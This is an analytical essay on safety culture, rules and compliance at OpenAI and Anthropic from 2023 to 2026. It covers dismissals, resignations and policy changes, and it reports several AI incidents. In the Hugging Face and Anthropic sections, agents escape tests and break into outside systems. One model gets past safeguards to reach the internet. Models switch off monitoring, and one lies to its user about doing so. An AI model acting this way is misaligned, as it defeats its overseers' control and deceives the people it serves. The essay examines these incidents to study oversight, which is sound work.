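Loyalty to a leader may not fully explain the threat, even in the case of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who fits that explanation best. He quit as soon as he heard the news, and an interviewee in *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner* sums up his attitude as "if Sam goes, I go." But he also had somewhere to go, since he and Altman were considering a new company or a department at Microsoft.

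The other employees had money at stake, since many received most of their pay as equity, which would lose much of its value if the company fell apart. Suppose an employee held shares worth $2 million and expected them to lose half their value unless Altman returned. She would want him back even if she disliked him, and would sign the same letter as a colleague who had no shares but admired him.

Separating the two motives would require evidence from employees whose financial interests conflicted with their loyalty, such as people who admired Altman but stood to gain from his removal. There were probably few of them. Some staff may also have signed because everyone around them was signing, like the conditional followers in the traffic-light experiments, or because they thought a collapse would be bad for humanity. Sutskever helped to remove Altman and then supported his return, which simple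 loyalty does not explain.

Whatever the motives, the revolt exposed a weakness in OpenAI's rules. The board had the power to dismiss the chief executive so that it could put the duty to humanity above the company's interests. But that power was useful only if the staff accepted the decision or the board was willing to lose them. Simon described a zone within which employees accept orders, and the dismissal fell well outside it.

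### Resignations and exit agreements in 2024

Jan Leike led OpenAI's work on alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act according to human intentions. He and Sutskever ran a team looking for ways to control AI more capable than all humans combined. Both resigned in May 2024. Leike said that safety culture and processes had come second to products (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). According to press reports, the team never received the 20 per cent of OpenAI's computing power that the company had promised.

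By August at least eight more people had left, including John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, according to Fortune (2024). Researchers change jobs for many reasons, so they may not all have left in protest. But if the people with the strongest safety norms are the most likely to leave, those who remain will see fewer colleagues acting on such norms, and the conditional followers among them will become less likely to do so themselves.

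The day after Leike left, the public learned that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise the company or disclose that the agreements existed. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The practice dated from at least 2019. It became public because Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign and told a journalist. OpenAI then told former employees that it would not enforce the terms.

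In the inequality *pF* + *D* > *G*, *F* is normally a penalty for breaking a rule, but OpenAI used these agreements to penalise candour. A company is certain to notice when a former employee criticises it in public, so *p* is close to 1. A former employee with $2 million in vested shares will speak only if staying silent would trouble her as much as losing the money. Kokotajlo was willing to lose his shares in order to speak, but a company cannot expect many of its staff to do the same.

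The agreements also created the kind of conflict of interest that OpenAI had promised in its charter to minimise. They make the earlier record hard to interpret, because few complaints from people who left between 2019 and early 2024 may mean either that they were satisfied or that they had signed the agreements.

By 2026 employees were resigning more publicly. In February the researcher Zoë Hitzig announced in The New York Times that she was resigning over OpenAI's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. According to Tech Brew (2026), she feared that financial interests would lead the company to break its promises about advertising. Caitlin Kalinowski left amid a dispute over a Pentagon deal that Altman admitted "looked opportunistic and sloppy", though she said on social media, as Gizmodo reported, that she deeply respected him and the team. Both women objected to decisions that OpenAI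 was free to make, not to breaches of its safety rules.

### Warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* says the agents used stolen credentials to get information they needed for a task.

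Two employees had emailed senior executives months earlier because they thought OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, according to a New York Times article reprinted by DT Next. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security protocols. Other staff had raised similar concerns for months, including about the software the company used to manage day-to-day safety, and said managers dismissed them or acted too slowly.

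Employees at OpenAI noticed a hazard, described it in writing and sent it to people who could act, as employees in a good safety culture should. But their warnings were subject to the same condition as inspections of the submarine Thresher, where inspectors could test pipe joints only if this did not delay the vessel. The employees lacked the authority to stop a test. The article describes channels for raising concerns, but no rule requiring an executive to halt a test or even record why it should continue.

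There are reasons to be cautious about drawing conclusions from this. The two employees are unnamed, although The New York Times saw their messages. The newspaper acknowledges that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. More importantly, journalists look for ignored warnings after a disaster but rarely write about warnings that turned out to be mistaken. If staff send executives 50 warnings a year, even careful executives will set some aside. It is also unclear whether the monitoring that the two employees wanted would have stopped these agents.

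Outsiders' experiences make the account more credible. In July, researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit group, reported a flaw that could expose a user's private chats. The report made no progress until the analyst Patrick Wardle contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who responded well. The official procedure should have worked without Wardle's personal contacts, which other researchers may not have.

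Drew Pusateri, a spokesman, told the newspaper that OpenAI took all such reports seriously, had internal channels for safety concerns and acted immediately on flaws that outsiders found. He also said the company needed to move faster. Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed escapes of their own, so OpenAI's culture cannot be the whole explanation. Kokotajlo, now a critic of OpenAI, blamed its "very bad security" in particular but thought its rivals were not much better.

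### Robinson's case against the culture

David Robinson spent about three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its frontier safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. He resigned and explained why in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. According to Financial Express, he argues that people should "look deeper than specific rules or new laws" and talk about culture.

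The culture Robinson describes began as a strength. OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", he wrote in a passage quoted in Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026). The company releases a model, watches what goes wrong and improves the safeguards, a method it calls iterative deployment. People who have succeeded this way become confident that they can solve problems as they arise. Robinson thinks this confidence and the rush from one launch to the next leave them too little time for care. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him as saying the moment calls for "a degree of humility that isn't natural" for such people.

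He wants AI companies to run like nuclear power stations or busy airports, where several layers of protection and slow planning stop one person's mistake from causing a disaster. He also wants new science to ensure that more capable models behave safely when nobody is watching.

Nuclear power and aviation also learned by trial and error. American utilities founded INPO only after Three Mile Island, and Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* points out that both industries' lessons came from disasters that killed thousands. Robinson argues that AI is different because losing control of a system could be irreversible and far worse than any single meltdown. If he is right, an AI company cannot count on surviving the accident from which it learns to be careful. Iterative deployment is much easier to defend if the worst accidents are recoverable.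 The dispute is therefore largely about how severe the hazard is, and people inside the industry disagree on that.

His contrast between culture and rules is less convincing, because layers of protection consist largely of rules, equipment and people with time to check, as in SUBSAFE and the American nuclear industry.

Culture affects how well multiple safeguards work. Suppose a company has two safeguards, each of which fails once in 100 tests. If they fail independently, both fail once in 10,000 tests. But if the same hurried team builds both, a fifth of the first safeguard's failures might come from a mistake that also disables the second. Both would then fail about once in 500 tests, even though the company could truthfully report that it had two safeguards. It is much harder to write a rule that gives people the time and independence to build a good second safeguard than to write one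 that requires a second safeguard.

Robinson's argument carries some weight because he helped write the rules and concluded that they were not enough. But it is one person's judgement, in an essay that defends his decision to leave. According to Tom's Hardware, he felt he should have stayed and fought for change, but thought the pace of work made that almost impossible.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

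Two days before the essay appeared, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who had all worked on safety. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the research organisation OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. The fullest account is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article.

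The trouble seems to have started on 1 September, when the website The Information claimed that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but showed less of its reasoning. Researchers read a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour, and the three researchers had been urging OpenAI to preserve their ability to do so. The company investigated the leak. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

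| | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They broke clear policies on handling sensitive information | They had raised safety concerns and worked closely with outsiders |
| Contact with outside experts | OpenAI had not approved Signal, though this was not the only reason | Korbak's job was to talk to METR; Balesni had permission to talk to Greenblatt |
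| Wang's access to an executive's email | The access itself was not a problem | OpenAI told her this was why it dismissed her; she had asked it to remove the access nearly a year before |
| Evidence made public | None on the individual cases | Their own statements; they say OpenAI gave them nothing in writing |

OpenAI's research leaders wrote on 9 October that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the researchers had published. They added that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports that Korbak had written a month earlier that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed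 to say so. His statement supports the company's claim that it tolerated open criticism, at least until then.

The company also had reason to worry about protecting its secrets. Besides the leak, The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* mentions the recent arrest of a man accused of bugging the company's meeting rooms. Disappearing messages removed evidence that could have cleared the researchers or proved the case against them. All three deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to reporters.

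Both accounts could be partly true, since a company may find a genuine breach and punish it more harshly because the person has been a nuisance. Korbak said that disappearing messages were basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. If so, one could test his suspicion by checking whether OpenAI had also dismissed staff who used them but had never criticised its safety work. Nobody has published this comparison. Balesni later offered a kinder explanation in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, saying part of him hoped the cause was just a badly run investigation mixed with "paranoia and lack of sleep".

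Whether or not the dismissals were fair, other employees will draw conclusions from them. A researcher who would lose $3 million in shares if OpenAI dismissed her might think that speaking frankly to an outside auditor carries a 1 per cent chance of dismissal. Frankness would then cost her $30,000 on average. If the dismissals raise her estimate to 5 per cent, the average cost rises to $150,000. OpenAI says that it dismissed the three for something else, but she cannot act on that reassurance without knowing what they did. Wang wrote, in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, that people who raised concerns "could be next, without being told why". Korbak said that former colleagues had already told him they were afraid to talk to third parties. He is not a neutral witness, and an independent survey would be better evidence.

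OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. More than two years later, OpenAI and experts it had hired still disagreed about when consulting outsiders counted as leaking. Korbak has asked companies to write clear rules on how staff may talk to auditors, which would protect both secrets and employees.

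### Training pauses and a cancelled release

OpenAI's main answer to its critics is that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", as a spokesperson said in a statement quoted by People Matters. The company had done both in the few weeks before the statement.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. With the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. It was the first OpenAI model to reach that level. The designation required stronger safeguards, so a company that cared only about speed would have had a reason to interpret the test results more leniently.

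Later that month a newer model got through safeguards that OpenAI had added and gained access to the internet. OpenAI reviewed its records and found earlier cases that it had missed. It disclosed these failures and paused training of its most advanced models. On 28 September it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised concerns. In the spring, by contrast, executives had set aside warnings to keep to a release date.

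Cancelling the model hurt OpenAI's business, but less than it might seem, because the next day the company launched a different model, GPT-6.1 Sol, at a fifth of Astra's price. The Standard reports that OpenAI considered the cancelled model unreliable and found that it often ignored instructions, which would have put off customers as well as safety researchers. Public pressure was also much greater than in the spring, and the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, was investigating the company's safety practices. Both raised the expected penalty for another accident. The decision shows that OpenAI can stop a launch, but not whether it would do so without a recent scandal.

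OpenAI's openness about incidents is stronger evidence in its favour. It let METR publish a detailed report on the Hugging Face attack in August, and it later disclosed two cases in which its models had switched off monitoring systems. In one case, Astra lied to the user about doing so. A company trying to hide its failures would probably not have volunteered this information. But OpenAI kept some control over what outsiders could publish, and METR said OpenAI had redacted some findings from another assessment.

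### Outside assessors arrive

The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to shut out independent experts, but it did not. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* agreements under which METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company.

The terms are more limited than Altman had promised. On 12 September he had pledged to match Anthropic's offer of embedded evaluators with the same access as employees, but assessors get only the access that OpenAI agrees their task requires. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements and the choice of assessors, but argues that the agreements fall short of that pledge and that OpenAI did not mention it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a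 team of six working at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the gaps affect its conclusions. The rule on conversations with employees is stricter. Apollo may publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer tells an assessor that her team routinely skips a check that leaves no record, and OpenAI declines to confirm this, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined, but not what she said. The rule guards against gossip and mistakes, but it works least well for breaches that only a frank employee can reveal, so it matters a great deal whether OpenAI's employees are now afraid to be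 frank.

### Broken rules, missing rules and costly compliance

| Episode | Rule or promise involved | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment Safety Board, 2023 | Review of models before release | Broken, according to the board's findings |
| Altman's dismissal and return, 2023 | The board's right to dismiss the chief executive | Used, but useless without the staff's support |
| Computing power for Leike's team | A fifth of OpenAI's total | Broken, according to press reports |
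| Exit agreements, 2019–2024 | No protection for critics who left | Missing |
| Warnings about monitoring, 2026 | No known duty to stop a test or answer a warning | Missing |
| Dismissal of the three researchers | Policy on sensitive information | Disputed; the limits on talking to auditors were unclear |
| Astra's Critical rating | Preparedness Framework | Followed, at the cost of extra safeguards |
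| GPT-6.1 Astra | Safety tests before release | Followed, at some commercial cost |
| Embedded assessors | Altman's pledge of employee-level access | Partly kept |

OpenAI did best when it had decided beforehand what a test result would require. Once Astra had met the Critical threshold, nobody had to persuade an executive that the matter was serious. OpenAI did worst when an employee had to convince a superior who was thinking about a deadline. This slightly favours Robinson's critics, since clearer rules would have helped with several of the failures. But his point still holds for the computing power, where the company made a clear promise and did not keep it.

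Timing may explain OpenAI's compliance better than the type of rule does. Every case in the table where following a rule meant giving something up dates from after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI may have learned from the attack, or its caution may fade as the attention does, as it did in the SUBSAFE programme after two decades without a loss. A few months of compliance under scrutiny are consistent with both possibilities.

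At the end of November, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, OpenAI proposed that all leading developers accept limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, and prove that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each new threshold. It said that it had lost ground to competitors because of its pause in September, and that companies should not suffer for being careful. The proposal is sensible, because a rule that binds everyone reduces what each company loses by following it. OpenAI also said that it would rather give up building superintelligent AI than risk humanity losing control of its future, and it urged other leading laboratories to adopt the same principle. Like the charter's promise to stop competing with a careful rival, this would require the company to put humanity's interests ahead of its own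 business.

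## Anthropic's safety policy and working culture, 2021 to 2026

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in 2021 to develop AI more cautiously. The company recruits people who share that aim. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), for example, includes an invitation to apply for jobs in AI risk management. But Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. The mission therefore gives staff reason both to follow safety rules and to resent the delays those rules cause.

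### Duties inside the company

Anthropic first published its frontier safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. A later version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July 2026.

| Who | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Officer | Approves decisions to develop or release models, interprets the policy, receives reports of breaches |
| Chief executive | Decides with the officer whether each risk assessment is adequate |
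| Board | Approves changes to the policy, hears about reported breaches every quarter |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders with no financial stake | Approves outside reviewers, can request a review |
| Outside firm | Checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed the main procedures |

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the dangers of its models. The company must show the full text to at least 200 employees, so many people would know if the public version left out something important.

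Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a great deal of power, because he interprets the rules, approves the models and hears complaints about both. The Navy's SUBSAFE programme divides such power among three offices. In October 2024 the job passed from one co-founder, Sam McCandlish, to another, Jared Kaplan, who was also chief science officer. A co-founder is hard to push aside, which helps when he has to refuse a release, but he also has a large stake in the company's success.

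The policy partly limits this power. An employee can report a suspected breach anonymously and can send the report to an executive who does not answer to the officer. If the report concerns the officer, it also goes to a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate every report and protect the person who made it. It also promises not to use agreements that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly, as OpenAI's exit agreements did.

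According to AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, Anthropic's reporting policy covers breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy but not all other misconduct. An employee who thinks the Responsible Scaling Policy is too weak cannot report that as a breach.

### The lapses of 2024

In October 2024 Anthropic published the results of its first review of its own compliance. In the fuller of two accounts, it listed four ways it had fallen short.

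| What the policy required | What staff did | How the company responded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities every three months | Finished the latest round three days late | Extended the interval to six months |
| Specified placeholder tasks for testing autonomy | Used other tasks without updating the policy, which was unclear on whether they had to | Clarified the rule |
| Tests that bring out a model's full ability | Left basic techniques out of some tests | Began tracking these gaps |
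| A safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale | Relied in one domain on observation and rough predictions | Noted the problem in the new policy |

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk, which is easy to accept for the first two. The third could matter more, because Anthropic's testers had sometimes left out techniques such as letting a model try several times and keeping the best answer. If a model completes a dangerous step in one attempt out of five, testers who let it try once will record a 20 per cent success rate, but someone who can make ten independent attempts and recognise a good answer will succeed about 89 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Anthropic thought it unlikely that its testers had seriously underestimated its models.

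The fourth lapse concerned the safety margin. Anthropic did not mention it in the shorter announcement, though it linked to the full list. In that announcement, Anthropic said its tests still showed that the models were sufficiently far from the thresholds.

The company concluded that it needed better tracking of compliance and more flexible rules. Rushed tests are often bad, so a longer interval may well be safer. But a company that loosens a rule after each breach will have fewer breaches to report the next year, even if its staff are no more careful.

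### What self-disclosure proves

Suppose two companies each make 1,000 decisions a year under a safety policy. The first complies in 97 per cent of decisions, and it finds and discloses 80 per cent of its 30 breaches, so it publishes 24. The second complies in only 80 per cent of decisions but finds and discloses 2 per cent of its 200 breaches, so it publishes four. Anyone who judged the companies by their number of disclosures would think the second was more careful.

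Anthropic has disclosed four lapses, so there were at least four breaches. The disclosures also show that someone looked for breaches and that the company accepted some embarrassment by publishing them. To calculate a compliance rate, an outsider would need to know how many times staff had to follow a rule and what share of breaches the company detects.

Some breaches are also much easier to find than others. Anyone can tell from the dates that a test was late, but a filter that is switched off can go unnoticed because a working filter also raises no alarms when users ask nothing dangerous. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse of this kind, which Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report. For eleven months, the company handled about 400,000 exchanges a day between its contractors and its models without the filters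 meant to block help with biological weapons. This was probably less dangerous than switching off the filters for the public, since contractors are a limited group chosen by the company. But such filters were central to the safeguards Anthropic introduced in May 2025.

*Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses other admissions in the same document, including one case in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of these reports but now thinks he was wrong, because Anthropic revealed alarming information it could have withheld. He says he would have expected mistakes at least as bad, but not that the company would disclose them all. His favourable view assumes that Anthropic did not leave out the worst, which readers of the report cannot check.

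Anthropic gave METR non-public material so that it could assess the part of the February 2026 Risk Report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) also published an updated review because it expected Anthropic to revise the report. The claim may still be true, but Anthropic had been more confident than its published argument justified. According to Mowshowitz, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but did not.

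### Dropping the pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

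On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this pledge with version 3.0 of its policy. Its promises to delay now depend on its competitors. For example, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it promises to delay its own if necessary, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It may still pause in other circumstances.

Anthropic could drop the pledge without breaking a rule because the policy had always allowed revisions. Similarly, if the engineer's company abolished the sign-off requirement at five o'clock, she could start her test without a signature at six and comply with every rule. An auditor who checked only for compliance would find nothing wrong, even though the company had abandoned its commitment to have a second person check each test.

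Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change:

1. It often could not tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not show that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either.
2. It had hoped that evidence of danger would persuade governments to act, but they had moved slowly and US politics had shifted towards competition and growth.
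3. It might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. A report by the research organisation RAND said that one level of security, meant to stop the most capable attackers, was "currently not possible".

The case of the army officers who signed for training that never took place supports the third reason, since they too faced rules they could not meet. Under Anthropic's old policy, a finding that a model had crossed a high threshold might have forced the company to pause for years, so everyone involved had a strong reason to find that it had not. Two weeks before it dropped the pledge, Anthropic wrote that ruling out one threshold took judgements "more subjective than we would like". People are tempted to deceive themselves when a rule is very burdensome and applying it depends on a subjective judgement. The company could also have defined the higher safeguards so loosely that they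 were easy to meet, but it said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

Mowshowitz wants companies to honour a threshold even when they think a particular case should not count, because people rushing towards a release will find reasons to make exceptions. He accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, since otherwise they would not dare to write strict ones. But he thinks they should need much better reasons than they do now, especially when a decision is pending. He expects Anthropic to change a threshold if a model crosses it harmlessly, and to take precautions if a model seems dangerous without crossing it. This works well as long as the company's judgement is good, but a pledge is meant to protect against bad judgement.

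The history of the pledge does not show whether Anthropic would have kept it if doing so had meant a large loss, because the company dropped it before the requirements it expected to be much harder took effect. By Anthropic's own account, it met the requirements that took effect in May 2025 "at reasonable costs". That same month, it also narrowed the security standard, which no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic presents the timing of its decision to drop the pledge as honest, since it did not wait until the pledge was about to stop a release.

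Anthropic has replaced the pledge with a published list of safety goals, and it grades its own progress towards them. The goals are not binding, but the company says it will try not to lower them just because it cannot meet them. By April 2026 it had met two, having launched some ambitious security projects and finished an internal report. This is only mildly encouraging, because launching a project is easier than completing it. Under the pledge, colleagues who cared mainly about the launch date also had a reason to help finish the safeguards, because Anthropic could not release a model without them. Missing a goal now leads to embarrassment rather than a blocked release, and that probably worries the safety teams most.

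### Tests that could reach the internet

On 30 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Staff had misconfigured the models' tests, leaving the models with internet access. Engineers use sign-off forms to prevent this kind of mistake. Anthropic either had no rule requiring such a check or had a check that failed.

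Staff did not notice the break-ins when they happened. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic found them in a large review prompted by events at OpenAI. The review covered 141,006 test runs, or about 47,000 for each known incident. No one could have read all those records by hand, and staff who believed the tests were isolated had little reason to look for an escape. Mowshowitz asks why anyone should trust Anthropic's assurance that its monitoring would catch a misbehaving model when it had missed these break-ins.

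In a follow-up letter published by his office, Congressman Greg Casar listed questions that he said Anthropic had not fully answered, including whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of such an incident. If someone had, managers failed to act on the warning, as two OpenAI employees say their own managers did. If nobody had, staff lacked the questioning attitude that nuclear operators try to teach. A stronger right to stop tests would help only in the first case, because in the second nobody would have thought to use it.

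PBS reported that both companies paused some of their evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how Anthropic restarted its internal cybersecurity tests in August with new safeguards. That month it also paused, for several weeks, the riskier environments in which unreleased models practise tasks during training, and kept some closed until a person could review them. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker protection. These controls do not depend on employees' dedication to the mission, which suggests that Anthropic no longer thought careful staff were enough.

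The pauses also count in the company's favour. Anthropic stopped valuable work a few months after dropping its general pledge to pause. But the pauses were short and partial and came after a public embarrassment, so they are weak evidence of what it would do if caution meant losing its lead.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, resigned in a post on X. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said their safety work was inadequate for the pressure under which people did it, though he did not call it fake. Anthropic has a channel for reporting breaches, but it is of little use for a complaint like this.

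Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. People rarely give up that much for a view they do not hold, so his sincerity is hard to doubt, though it does not show that he judged the danger correctly.

Many of Coxon's colleagues seem to have agreed with him. "It's what we've all been saying," one wrote in a group chat, according to a New York Times article reprinted by The Irish Times. Another said that Coxon "took the group chat public" and that this was good. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He says outright in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) that Coxon is correct. Four days after the resignation, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, published an essay calling for slower progress.

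Anthropic's employees could evidently tell each other that they were afraid, which is valuable in a company that needs people to speak up. But Coxon also said that executives and senior researchers toned down their fears for the press. This openness inside the company may also have made it easier for employees to carry on. If everyone in a chat says the danger is grave and then comes to work the next day, a new recruit learns that worried people keep working.

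### Whether belief in the mission makes staff stricter

Mowshowitz wrote in October that Anthropic puts considerable effort into its safety culture. He sees the results especially among its technical staff, who he says show much more understanding and responsibility than people at other laboratories. But he finds that much of the company does not share this culture. He says some staff believe that all the problems are ordinary ones and that Anthropic will muddle through because it is better run than its rivals. The July incidents are a good reason to doubt that, since Anthropic found its own failures only after a rival's failures prompted it to look.

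His account rests on undocumented conversations with people he did not choose at random. He also thinks superintelligent AI could kill everyone, so he would probably find almost any company complacent. But he praises Anthropic's candour, which makes his criticism more persuasive.

In the inequality *pF* + *D* > *G*, belief in the mission can increase both *D*, the discomfort of breaking a rule, and *G*, the gain from breaking it. Suppose, as before, that the engineer's expected penalty is $1,000 and meeting her deadline is worth $5,000 to her. If she cares little about the mission and *D* is $2,000, she skips the signature. If she believes in it and *D* is $10,000, she waits. But suppose a less careful rival is about to release its own model, and she values the time saved for her own company at another $8,000. Then *G* is $13,000, more than the $11,000 on the other side, and her concern for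 safety leads her to skip the signature.

If this is right, believers will be stricter than other staff in ordinary weeks but may be no stricter just before a launch. A company could test this by having outsiders inspect a random sample of sign-offs from both periods. Employees' own reports would be too unreliable.

A simple experiment could show whether Anthropic's employees excuse their own firm, as people do when they commit misconduct out of loyalty. Researchers would give employees a realistic description of a safety lapse, tell half of them that it happened at Anthropic and the other half that it happened at OpenAI, and ask how serious it was. If the group told that it happened at Anthropic rated it as less serious, they would be excusing their own firm. Employees would have to answer anonymously, and before hearing about a similar real lapse.

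It would be harder to find out whether Anthropic makes its staff careful or hires careful people. Researchers could measure how closely recruits follow rules in their first weeks and again a year later. If recruits were already careful at the start, hiring would explain more than training. Researchers could also compare people who joined for the mission with people from aviation or nuclear power, who are used to having others check their work and to stopping a job when a signature is missing. The first group may care deeply about the dangers of AI without having that experience. But Mowshowitz says that, as far as he knows, Anthropic does not hire people from those industries.

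## Norms shared by AI companies and their employees

Researchers often move between AI companies, so a safety norm established at one could spread to others. Outsiders can rarely tell whether this has happened. One exception is the norm of publishing a safety report with each major new model, because anyone can check whether the report exists. These reports, known as system cards or model cards, describe how a company tested the model, what dangers it found and what safeguards it added.

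### A safety report with every major model

In July 2023, seven companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, made the norm a promise to the White House. They said they would report on every major public release more powerful than the best existing models. Eight more companies signed the commitments that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

Nolan and Kahn (2025) report in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google agreed safety reports should cover tests for dangerous abilities, important limitations, effects on society, and the results of attempts to make the model misbehave. Google made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct in October 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

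Companies faced no fines for breaking these promises. But rivals, journalists and politicians can notice on launch day if a report is missing, so a company that breaks the norm can expect some embarrassment. This made the norm more likely than most to spread without enforcement.

### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 as its most capable model yet, without a safety report. In *Google breaks its promises*, the newsletter Transformer compared Google unfavourably with Anthropic, OpenAI "and even Meta". On 2 April Google said a report was forthcoming, and two weeks later it published a six-page model card. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that an AI governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome". A longer report followed in late June.

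Google could argue that it had kept to its own timetable, since it had called the first version a preview and its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) promised a detailed technical report only after the 2.5 series became generally available. But the public could already use the preview, so people were already exposed to any dangers the model posed.

In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of a breach of trust. They asked it to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to publish reports on a fixed timetable. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Google stood by its reporting but said the UK's AI Security Institute had tested its models, including Gemini 2.5, which it had previously declined to confirm. Google released more information under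 pressure, but in the statement Nolan quotes, it did not promise to report earlier next time.

Other companies could also say they accepted the norm while interpreting it to suit themselves. OpenAI published its report on its Deep Research model weeks late, and said it would not publish one on GPT-4.1 because that was "not a frontier model". Critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 too short.

### xAI's missing report on Grok 4

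Elon Musk's company xAI, which had not signed the White House commitments, broke the norm more openly. Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* that the company released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no safety report, though it claimed to have tested the model internally.

Researchers at rival companies publicly objected. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless". According to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*, Boaz Barak of OpenAI pointed out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek customarily publish such reports. He included Google only three months after it published a card late, so he apparently thought a late report much less serious than none. He also seems to have expected Chinese companies to follow the norm.

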